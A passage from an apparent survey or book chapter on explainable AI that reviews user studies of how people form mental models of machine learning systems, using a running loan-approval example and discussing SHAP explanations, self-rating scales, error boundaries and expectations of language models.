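A single open question cannot separate these possibilities. Baer and colleagues recommend thinking aloud or follow-up interviews, but those also rely on words. Three further tasks would give more distinct results:

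| Why the stated rule was wrong | Highlighted curve on which the stated and real rules disagree | Obvious peak or valley without a heatmap | Choosing the right description from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Follows the real rule | Succeeds | Fails |
| Skill only at using the heatmap | Follows the real rule | Guesses | Fails |
| Another rule that usually agrees | Follows the stated rule | Depends on the rule | Picks the other rule |
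| Poor wording or coding | Follows the real rule | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If someone says that curves in one class "trend upwards", the researcher can show a rising curve with a valley in the highlighted stretch. A person who relies on the trend will put it in the wrong class. Each task needs several curves to rule out luck, and the list has to come last because reading it could teach people the rule. Participants should also be able to see some curves when they choose from the list. Shanks and St. John argue that a test of what people can report should offer the same reminders as the test of what they can do, since otherwise people may fail only because they can't recall what they know.

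Another check would be to give each participant's description to someone who has never seen the task. If these newcomers could classify curves correctly from a description that the coders had marked as wrong, the coding would be at fault. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) addresses a similar question about the simulated sugar factory.

### A stricter test or a different one

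Stating the rule may seem like a harder version of predicting, since the user must know the rule and put it into words. If so, everyone who states the rule should predict well, while some good predictors should fail to state it. The results with fully correct heatmaps come close to this pattern, because 12 of the 14 people who stated the rule scored at least 80%.

With 85% correct heatmaps, nine of the 17 people who named the rule scored below that line. This is weak evidence against the idea because the heatmap pointed slightly to one side of the real peak or valley, so a person could know the rule and apply it to the wrong part of the curve. Some may also have mentioned peaks without knowing much more.

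Berry and Broadbent's results are a better reason to think the tests measure different things. Instruction improved people's answers but not their control, and it should have improved both if stating a rule were just a harder version of using it. The employee who can recite a forty-page rule but is slow to apply it shows a similar gap.

Asking users to state the rule is best treated as a separate test from asking them to predict outputs, and it measures global understanding less directly. The aim is to find out whether users can anticipate the outputs, so someone who does so reliably shouldn't lose marks for being inarticulate. The main advantage of asking for the rule is that it can reveal mistakes about cases the prediction test happens to omit. A test with 20 randomly chosen loan applications might contain none with a co-signer, and someone who believes the refused applicant's rule would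 then get full marks. Asking that person how the bank decides would expose the mistake straight away.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* both recommend asking users to predict the model's outputs and explain their reasoning. A researcher can then derive predictions from the rule a user states and compare them with the predictions the user made. If the two sets match, that suggests the user follows the rule they describe. If they differ, the stated rule is a poor guide to what the user will expect from the model.

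Analysing what people say is slow, so *Metrics for Explainable AI* suggests doing it with only 10 to 12 participants. If their mental models match their performance, later studies could measure performance alone. That is reasonable for comparing groups, since both measures in Baer and colleagues' experiment dropped at the same point. It would be risky for assessing individuals, because among 12 people who had seen fully correct heatmaps, a researcher could expect two or three who predicted well but could not name the rule.

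## Forming a general picture from explanations of single cases

Many tools explain one output at a time and leave users to work out the general pattern themselves. Users can get that pattern wrong even if every explanation they saw was true. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) criticised user studies for testing such explanations without checking what picture of the whole model people had formed from them.

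### How a true explanation leads to a false rule

The bank told the refused applicant that the prior default was the reason for the refusal and that a co-signer would have reversed it. Both statements are true of case 3, but both suggest general rules that are false. From the first, the applicant might wrongly conclude that people with a clean record will never be refused. The model refuses a large loan to someone with a clean record and a co-signer. From the second, the applicant might wrongly conclude that a co-signer always helps. Adding a co-signer to an application for a large loan changes nothing for someone who has defaulted, and it turns an approval into a refusal for someone with a clean record.

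Both mistakes come from interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Without interaction, generalising from single cases would be much safer. Suppose a model simply added up points for each feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃).

If the features are independent, the SHAP score for feature j is gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ. It depends only on that feature's value, so a prior default would get the same score in every application. A user who saw the scores for one application and for its exact opposite would know the score for both values of every yes/no feature, and could work out any other output by addition.

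In the loan model, the score for having a co-signer changes from case to case. A positive score counts towards refusal.

| Application with a co-signer | Model's output | Score for the co-signer | What a user might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 5: small loan, no default | approve | 0 | Co-signers make no difference |
| Case 6: large loan, no default | refuse | +0.25 | Co-signers hurt |
| Case 7: small loan, prior default | approve | −0.25 | Co-signers help |
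| Case 8: large loan, prior default | refuse | 0 | Co-signers make no difference |

Seeing two cases isn't enough either. Cases 3 and 6 are exact opposites, so their explanations together give a score for every value. A user who added up these scores to predict the other six applications would be right about cases 4 and 8 and wrong about cases 2 and 7. For cases 1 and 5, the scores would cancel out and give no answer. An attentive user might notice that lacking a co-signer counts towards refusal in case 3, while having one counts towards refusal in case 6. That could not happen in a model that only added up points, because each feature's scores would have to average zero.

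People do generalise from explanations of single cases. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation showed curves of how a single applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. When features interact, such curves can differ in shape between applicants. All nine participants assumed that the trends for this applicant would hold for others. They also assumed that the feature with the steepest curve was the most important, although the curves do not show importance.

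### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

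Chromik and colleagues list four proposed causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They can name a system's main parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea what a complete explanation would include, whereas it is obvious what counts as knowing the capital of France. Finally, most people get little practice at explaining complex things.

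*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses a further cause: people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The question "How does this work?" can refer to either. This confusion matters less for global understanding, which concerns a model's behaviour.

Chromik and colleagues expected the first two causes to affect people who see SHAP scores. Users might condense many cases into a rule of thumb and forget the cases that don't fit. Because SHAP reduces a complicated model to one number per feature, users might also think that knowing the features and some of their scores is enough to understand the model.

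### Learning a loan model case by case

Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform that predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. Red cells marked features that raised the risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked features that lowered it. Hovering over a cell showed by how much. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also load another 16 requests or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

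A moderator supervised 40 participants over video, and another 107 took part unsupervised through a crowdsourcing site. The crowd workers first spent up to five minutes with predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, described in 50 to 100 words how the model worked, answered eight test questions and saw their results. They rated their understanding after each stage. On the scale, 1 meant being able to name the features, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant also understanding the exact effect of each value and how features interact.

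| Average self-rating, out of 7 | Supervised (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test questions, participants had to choose which of five ranges the model's prediction fell into. In the other two, they had to pick which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group got 2.85 out of eight right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. These averages are about 16% and 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. This small gain may not have come from the explanations, because everyone had seen them before the test and some people could have relied on common sense about lending.

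Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, which gives an idea of what went wrong. They looked for patterns in the colours and used unusual cells as starting points. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found a counterexample after loading more requests. Others remembered fragments, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. All six realised that features interacted, but often misjudged by how much. Some said they found it hard to tell when an unusual case should change their general picture.

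### An illusion or a bad mark

Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, and that testing their knowledge exposed it. An alternative explanation is that people were simply reacting to a poor score. The crowd workers' ratings support this alternative. They hardly changed while people described the model and took the test, then fell by a full point once people saw their results, when 72 of the 107 lowered their rating. Even crowd workers who got five of the eight questions right, which is far better than guessing, tended to lower theirs. They may have judged their score as they would a school test.

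The supervised group's ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they had described the model but before they had seen any test questions, so a bad mark can't explain this fall. It accounts for three quarters of their total drop and is the same effect that Rozenblit and Keil found. The supervised participants spent 11 minutes on their descriptions, compared with seven for the crowd workers, so they may have noticed more gaps in their understanding. The moderator's presence might also have made them more modest.

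Regression to the mean, the statistical tendency for extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, is also an unlikely explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* attributes part of the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people overestimate their skills, to this tendency. But Chromik and colleagues did not select people with high ratings, so regression to the mean should not have lowered the average for the whole group.

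The drop in the crowd workers' ratings is harder to interpret, because they saw the model's answers and the SHAP scores for every test question along with their results, and so learned more about the model at the same time as they learned how well they had done. It is also unclear whether their initial rating of 4.75 was too high. A rating of 4 only meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and a person could understand that and still be bad at predicting a borrower's risk to within 20 percentage points. Asking people to guess their test score before they saw it would have tested overconfidence more directly.

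Both explanations, though, raise the same problem for using self-ratings as a measure. In both groups, making eight predictions, most of them wrong, did not lower people's ratings unless someone told them how they had done.

### Feeling able to generalise

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared people's confidence in generalising with their ability to do it. In the experiment, 400 French adults, in four groups of 100, imagined that an AI system had refused them credit. One group received no explanation, and another saw SHAP-style scores for the refusal. A third learned how far they would have to change the amount or duration of the loan to get it approved. The fourth saw the model's full rule, a points system in which the bank would approve the loan if the total exceeded a threshold.

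| | No explanation | Feature scores | Changes that would reverse the refusal | Points system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested: which way two features had counted (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Tested: effect of changing two other features (0–2) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| Felt: could predict the output for another application (1–7) | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 5.02 |

The feature scores gave people the best grasp of why the model had refused them, but left them no better at predicting what would happen if, for instance, they had more past loans. They still felt more able to predict the outcomes of other applications. People who had learned which changes would reverse the refusal also felt more able to predict, but did worse on the test than people with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that this kind of explanation draws attention to the features people can change and away from the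 rest. Only the points system improved both people's confidence in predicting other decisions and their accuracy on the test.

The test had only two questions, both about changes to the participant's own application, whereas the rating was about another application. Participants could answer "I don't know", which scored nothing. Someone who always guessed between the other two answers would have scored 1 on average, and only the points group beat that. The low score of 0.56 could therefore mean that people had false beliefs or that more of them chose "I don't know". The points system also belonged to a different, simpler model, which added up its features and so had no interactions to learn. The experiment shows that people generalise more easily from a simple model with its full rule on display than from a neural network with a local explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage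 came from the explanation.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, examined what people read into an explanation. They showed 200 adults in the United Kingdom four explanations of models that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to confirm or rule out only one of the statements.

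One explanation was a map of how a person's predicted risk would change with two features, such as body mass index and glucose. 85% of people correctly judged statements about what the map showed. But the map did not show whether these two were the most influential of the person's seven features, and fewer than 39% recognised that they couldn't infer this. The best result for any explanation was 39%, for one describing a change that would reverse the prediction.

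For statements that an explanation left open, people who wrongly thought they knew the answer were generally more confident than those who recognised that they didn't. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four explanations.

These results may exaggerate the problem. "Impossible to infer" was always the right answer to the unsettled statements, and people may expect a survey question to have a more definite answer. Some participants could also have drawn on general knowledge. One statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, which is a sensible guess about the model even though the explanation didn't show it.

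### What rating scales can and cannot show

Many studies of explanations use rating scales to measure how well users feel they understand. Xuan and colleagues describe a common one, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which asks, among other things, whether an explanation is understandable and meets the user's needs. Such ratings help researchers find out whether an explanation is confusing or leaves out something people want to know. They are also easy to collect, and may be all a developer needs to choose between two layouts.

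But they measure people's opinion of an explanation, and a person can understand an explanation perfectly without understanding the model. The refused applicant could give the bank's explanation the highest rating because it was clear and true and answered the question. In the 2024 study of disease-risk models, participants found the two-feature map and the chart of feature importance easier to understand than the other two explanations, but these two were also among the explanations whose limits they most often missed.

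Asking people directly how well they understand the model doesn't solve the problem, because they can only compare what they know with their own idea of full understanding. Someone who doesn't know that the loan model treats large loans differently when there is a co-signer can't account for that gap in their rating. That may be why ratings predicted individual performance so poorly in the experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Baer and colleagues.

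People's ratings of their own understanding can fall as they learn more. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed seven machine learning developers about the usual global ranking of features, which orders them by the average size of their SHAP scores. The developers then saw three more rankings of the same features, based on other summaries of the scores, and became less sure that they understood the model. That was probably an improvement, because the first ranking had left out important details. In a model that predicted people's incomes, capital gains ranked third by average score but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a much lower average score but was in the top three for 34%.

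If a new explanation raises people's ratings of their own understanding, that alone doesn't show that they understand the model better. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised both people's trust in an AI system and their ratings of how well they understood its decisions. Those ratings don't show whether people could have predicted the system's next decision. Ratings are more informative alongside a prediction test, because researchers can then check whether the people who feel they understand a model are the ones who can predict its decisions.

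### Whether a global explanation does better

If people generalise badly from single cases, a global explanation seems a natural alternative. The points system in John-Mathews's experiment is encouraging, but most models are too complicated for such a short rule. Studies comparing local and global explanations of more realistic systems have so far given little clear evidence about which works better.

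*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of a system that recommends research papers, each with 30 computer science researchers. The local explanation listed two to four terms that had led the system to recommend a paper. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that counted most in general. Some participants used each kind separately, and others had both together.

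In the first study, people who saw both explanations felt more able to say how the system should change to give better recommendations. But none of the differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The second study did not confirm the result, although it worded the question differently.

The second study also included a small prediction test, a form of relative simulation. Participants ranked three papers in the order they thought the system would put them, and got a point if they put last the paper that the system had wrongly ranked low. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but each person gave only one ranking per condition, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The recommender also added up weights for terms, which made its local explanations unusually safe to generalise from. A model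 with strong interactions would better test whether people need a global explanation.

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) used models that do have interactions. Their decision trees predicted whether a patient had a high risk of heart disease. The local explanation gave the conditions that put a particular patient at high risk. The global explanation listed all the rules that led to a high-risk prediction and marked the one that applied to the patient. Each of the 49 participants in the analysis saw both kinds of explanation, for simpler and more complex trees. They rated how well they understood what the model would do for another patient and selected the features they thought were important to it.

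| | Local, simpler tree | Local, complex tree | Global, simpler tree | Global, complex tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding of another patient's prediction (0–1) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Share of features wrongly selected or left out | 7% | 13% | 19% | 30% |

People felt they understood the model about equally well with local and global explanations, but they made more mistakes with the global ones. This does not show that global explanations made their understanding worse, because the right answer differed between the two. After a local explanation, it was the set of features that had led to one patient's prediction, while after a global explanation it was every feature in the tree. Someone who selected only the features relevant to the patient would have got full marks after a local explanation and lost marks after a global one.

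The comparison between simpler and more complex trees is fairer. With both kinds of explanation, people made more mistakes about the complex trees, yet their ratings barely changed. The wording caused part of the difficulty. The explanations used "even if" for features that seemed to count against the prediction, as in "high risk even if not a heavy smoker", and half or more of the participants left these features out. Others confused the different measures of cholesterol.

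Naming the features in a tree is much easier than predicting its outputs. Researchers could compare local and global explanations directly by taking a model that has interactions and explaining it locally to some people and globally to others. They would then remove the explanations and ask everyone to predict the model's outputs for new cases from every region.

### Letting users ask questions

Another approach keeps the local explanations but changes how people explore them. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* tested this in 2024 with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers recruited 200 people without expertise in AI and analysed the results of 107. One group read a report with all the explanations for each case. The other could get the same explanations by choosing questions from a list, such as which features mattered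 most for this person or what would happen if one of them changed.

In the final test, which showed no explanations, the group that had asked questions predicted the model's outputs better than the report group. Going by the reported statistics, a randomly chosen person from the question group would have outscored one from the report group about 65% of the time. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in prediction.

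The participants who understood the model best asked more questions about the effect of changing individual features, and they usually began by asking which features mattered most. This could mean such questions help, or only that more motivated people ask more of them. Surprisingly, both the best and the worst performers rated questions about changing a feature as the least useful.

The main weakness is that the analysis left out almost half of the participants. The researchers excluded, among others, participants who justified a prediction by "work-life balance", a random feature added to catch people who weren't paying attention. If one way of presenting the explanations made this mistake more likely, the exclusions could have distorted the comparison. The remaining groups were nearly equal in size, at 54 and 53, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

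Letting people ask questions doesn't necessarily correct a wrong generalisation they have already made. In the 2026 interviews about credit limits, participants later saw several explanations side by side and then talked to a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Many kept their original misreadings. One person who had studied a local ranking of features was confused when the global ranking differed, because the chatbot's answers didn't mention that a local ranking applies to only one applicant.

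*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) had proposed combining explanations to prevent unwarranted generalisations. After the interviews, Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that also stated the limits of each explanation it showed. If a user asked something the explanation couldn't answer, the chatbot said why and offered one that could.

In the test, 316 people studied two sample applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Among people who saw local feature scores, accuracy was 49% for those who had studied without a chatbot, 62% for those who had used a chatbot that only stated the limits, and 76% for those who had used the full version. For the curves, the corresponding figures were 40%, 49% and 72%.

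For the feature scores, accuracy on the four questions that the explanation did answer rose from 68% without a chatbot to 80% with the full version. On the six where "cannot tell" was correct, the reported figures imply a rise from about 37% to 73%. The gain on the first four suggests that the chatbot did more than teach people to answer "cannot tell", which would have scored 60% if given every time. The chatbot groups also spent five or six minutes longer on the study than the group without one, but extra time can't account for the difference between the two chatbots, because people spent about equally long with each.

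The test measured whether people knew what they could infer from an explanation, which is only part of what they need to predict the model's decisions. One question was whether raising a feature would also raise other applicants' scores. Someone who answers "cannot tell" has avoided a false generalisation but still doesn't know what the model will do with the next applicant.

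## Knowing how a model decides and knowing when it is wrong

A person could know what a model will do with the next applicant without knowing whether that decision is a mistake. The loan table gives only the model's outputs, and finding mistakes also requires the right answers. Suppose people with a prior default and no co-signer fail to repay their loans, and everyone else repays. The bank should then refuse only the first group, but the model also refuses other people.

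| Application | Right answer | Model's output | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No co-signer, no prior default (cases 1 and 2) | approve | approve | no |
| No co-signer, prior default (cases 3 and 4) | refuse | refuse | no |
| Co-signer, small loan (cases 5 and 7) | approve | approve | no |
| Co-signer, large loan (cases 6 and 8) | approve | refuse | yes |

Under this assumption, the refused applicant's rule perfectly predicts who will repay, but it does not correctly describe how the model decides.

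### Three kinds of knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that had measured people's understanding of AI systems. Every measure concerned the right answer to the task, the model's answer, or model error. If y(x) is the right answer for input x and f(x) is the model's output, model error is

e(x) = 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)],

which equals 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right.

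A user can know who will repay, what the model will decide, or where the model is wrong without knowing the other two. An experienced loan officer who has never used the model may know who will repay but not what the model will decide. A programmer who has read the code can predict all eight outputs without knowing anything about lending. A manager might read that the model is always wrong about large loans with a co-signer and right about everything else. If the manager isn't told what the model decides, they know where the errors are but can't predict an output or say who will repay.

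When there are only two possible answers, a person who knows any two of these can work out the third: the right answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. For example, a person who can tell huskies from wolves, and has learned that the model labels any animal in the snow a wolf, can work out that it will mislabel a husky in the snow. With more than two possible answers, this doesn't always work. A doctor may know the right diagnosis and that the model will miss it, but not which wrong diagnosis it will give.

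Users who are usually right about both the model's output and the correct answer can still be poor at telling when the model is wrong. Suppose a user predicts the model's output correctly 90% of the time and knows the right answer 90% of the time, and that these mistakes are independent of each other and of the model's errors. With two possible answers, the user judges correctly whether the model is wrong if both beliefs are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the user would do better by always assuming it is right, which would be correct in 90% of cases. About two thirds of the errors the user expects would not be errors.

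Researchers therefore can't treat a test of one kind of knowledge as a test of another. Forward simulation measures what users know about the model's answers. Asking users for the right answer measures their knowledge of the task. If they can see the model's output, a question with two possible answers also measures whether they can recognise an error, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### What an explanation can add

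Most explanations describe the model, so it is not obvious that they should help people notice its mistakes. Chen and colleagues proved two results about users who bring no intuitions about the task:

- If users can't see the model's output, an explanation can help them predict it.
- If users can see the output, an explanation derived only from the model can't improve their knowledge of the right answer or of model error.

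The first result holds because the explanation depends on the model and so carries information about its output. For the second result, Chen and colleagues assume that the output is the best prediction the model can make. An explanation derived only from the model contains no information about the world that the model lacks, so users with no knowledge of their own can't improve on that prediction and should accept it every time. They therefore can't achieve better results with the model than the model would achieve alone.

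Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who doesn't understand human language but sorts texts by topic with the help of a model. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sports, but can't tell whether the association is sensible. The programmer who knows the loan model's code but nothing about lending is in the same position.

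People who know something about the task can do better. A loan officer who reads the loan model's full rule may find it odd that adding a co-signer can lead to a refusal, and suspect an error. But such intuitions can also mislead. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a real clue to whether a review was fake, even though it seems irrelevant. The fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review are less likely to name a specific street or neighbourhood.

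Even assuming that the output is the model's best prediction, a confidence figure can help users judge how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose one output comes with a confidence of 51% and another with 99%, and both figures are accurate. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should still accept both, since each is more likely right than wrong. But they can expect far more errors among outputs at 51%, which would help them decide what to have an expert check. So the second result holds for yes-or-no judgements about whether an output is wrong, but not for judgements about how likely an error is.

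Both results concern single outputs. Chen and colleagues extend the argument informally to global understanding. People can better understand how the model decides by watching many outputs, but without knowledge of the task they still can't find out where it is wrong. One remedy is to include information about errors in the explanation, such as that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature.

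Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people use their intuitions, although it did not test the theorems directly. They asked 242 people to predict whether eight invented people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each person's age and education, an AI's prediction, and which of the two features had influenced that prediction more. Half of the predictions were surprising because they gave low incomes to people with master's degrees or high incomes to people who had only been to middle school.

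For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the names of the features with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for those who knew what the features were. Knowing the features gave people grounds for doubt, but we can't tell whether their doubts were justified, because the invented people had no true incomes.

The explanation made less difference. Among the 70 participants who thought that education mattered more than age and that both raised income, agreement with the unsurprising predictions was 90.7% when the explanation pointed to education and 83.6% when it pointed to age.

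### Learning where a system fails

People who receive feedback about right answers can learn where a system fails even if they know nothing about the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game about an assembly line. Players decided whether each object was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting paid off only for objects on which Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

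The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random and did not expect players to learn it. Players could score well only by learning Marvin's error boundary, which separates the inputs Marvin gets right from those it gets wrong. In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

One player of this version lost money on a small red circle and learned to reject Marvin's answers for small red circles. The player then lost money on small blue circles before learning to reject those too. After about 45 rounds, the player had worked out that colour didn't matter and made few further mistakes. Bansal and colleagues describe the early belief as over-fitted, because it covered only some of the errors. A player who rejected Marvin's answers for all small objects would have over-generalised.

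The researchers hired 25 online workers to play each version. On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. They did better when one description covered all the errors, such as "red squares", than when two were needed, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider.

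Randomness also made learning harder. When Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects in the error region but right about everything outside it, players' choices improved over time. When it was wrong about 85% of objects inside the region and 15% outside, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

This last result may exaggerate how hard the pattern was to learn, because the payoffs also changed. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the error region now earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, so even someone who knew the region perfectly had little to gain from accepting it. The study may also overstate how well people learn, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, and this could have excluded people who tried to learn the pattern and failed.

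Outside a game, people rarely get such complete feedback. The loan model's errors are all refusals of people who would have repaid. The bank never lends to these people, so it never discovers the errors, and its staff could use the model for years without learning where it fails.

### Beliefs about general-purpose models

The loan model has eight possible inputs and Marvin's objects had a handful of features, but a chatbot accepts any text. Its replies are also usually too long to predict word for word. Someone who asks for a travel itinerary, for example, can't predict what it will contain. A user's general picture of the chatbot is mostly a belief about which requests it will handle well.

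People can still form expectations about a chatbot's answers when there are only a few options. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. These mistakes were about the model's answers, and measuring what people believe about its errors requires a different kind of test.

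In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked people directly how well an AI would do. In January 2023, 203 people each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the actual scores.

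The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats the score that person i gets on question set j as depending on the difference between the person's ability and the set's difficulty:

scoreᵢⱼ depends on aᵢ − dⱼ.

Researchers normally estimate ability and difficulty from actual scores. Kelly and colleagues also used the scores that participants expected the AI to get, which let them estimate how able participants thought the AI was and how difficult they thought each set would be for it.

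Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. For participants who did receive feedback, the researchers had chosen language models whose scores roughly matched those of the people in the comparison. These participants adjusted their estimates within four to six sets, but at the end they still rated the better-scoring AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally good person. For the lower-scoring AI, the difference was about 0.2 points.

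Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But they expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together more than another person's would, although the true patterns were similar. For example, participants who saw the lower-scoring AI's first results reduced their estimates in all four topics, even though they had underestimated it in mathematics and video games. By the last round, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

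People overrated the AI partly because of which models the researchers picked. A current model would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so the same expectations might now be too low. The finding that people expect one system's abilities to go together doesn't depend on how good the AI is. However, the researchers chose a model for each topic separately to match human scores, so the "AI system" could combine different models and have a more human pattern of strengths than any single one. Expecting linked abilities may have been a reasonable first guess, but people held on to it too firmly after up to 15 rounds of scores that contradicted it.

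### Generalising from one answer to another

People usually see a chatbot answer only a few questions before deciding what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how one answer changes what people expect of others. Let b(x | f) be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. The person then sees the model's answer to a different question, x′, and their belief becomes b(x | x′, f). Vafa and colleagues call this updated belief the human generalization function. What the person inferred from the one answer is the change in belief,

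Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

They use an example from mathematics to show why a better model can give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user may correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of questions, it gets two-thirds right. The first model gets everything right because the user gives it only arithmetic.

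The user still gets more right answers from the second model, so whether they are worse off depends on how bad mistakes are. Suppose there is one question of each kind, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c. The first model is then worth 1 to the user and the second is worth 2 − c, so the second is worth less whenever c is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues measured how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds.

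The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the survey answers, and it could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's beliefs. It predicted that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colour would lower their confidence in the model's answers about chemistry, whereas a right answer would make little difference.

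Real models often did not match these expectations. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked three soccer players as they swapped positions. This made people more confident that it would solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

The researchers then scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs about each model matched its performance. A model scored highly if people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. The score gave more weight to doubts about wrong answers as the confidence a user would need before relying on the model increased. The table shows the scores for four models, with 1 being a perfect score.

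| Confidence the user needs | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when the user needed only 50% confidence and worst when the user needed 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because people become overconfident after seeing a few good answers.

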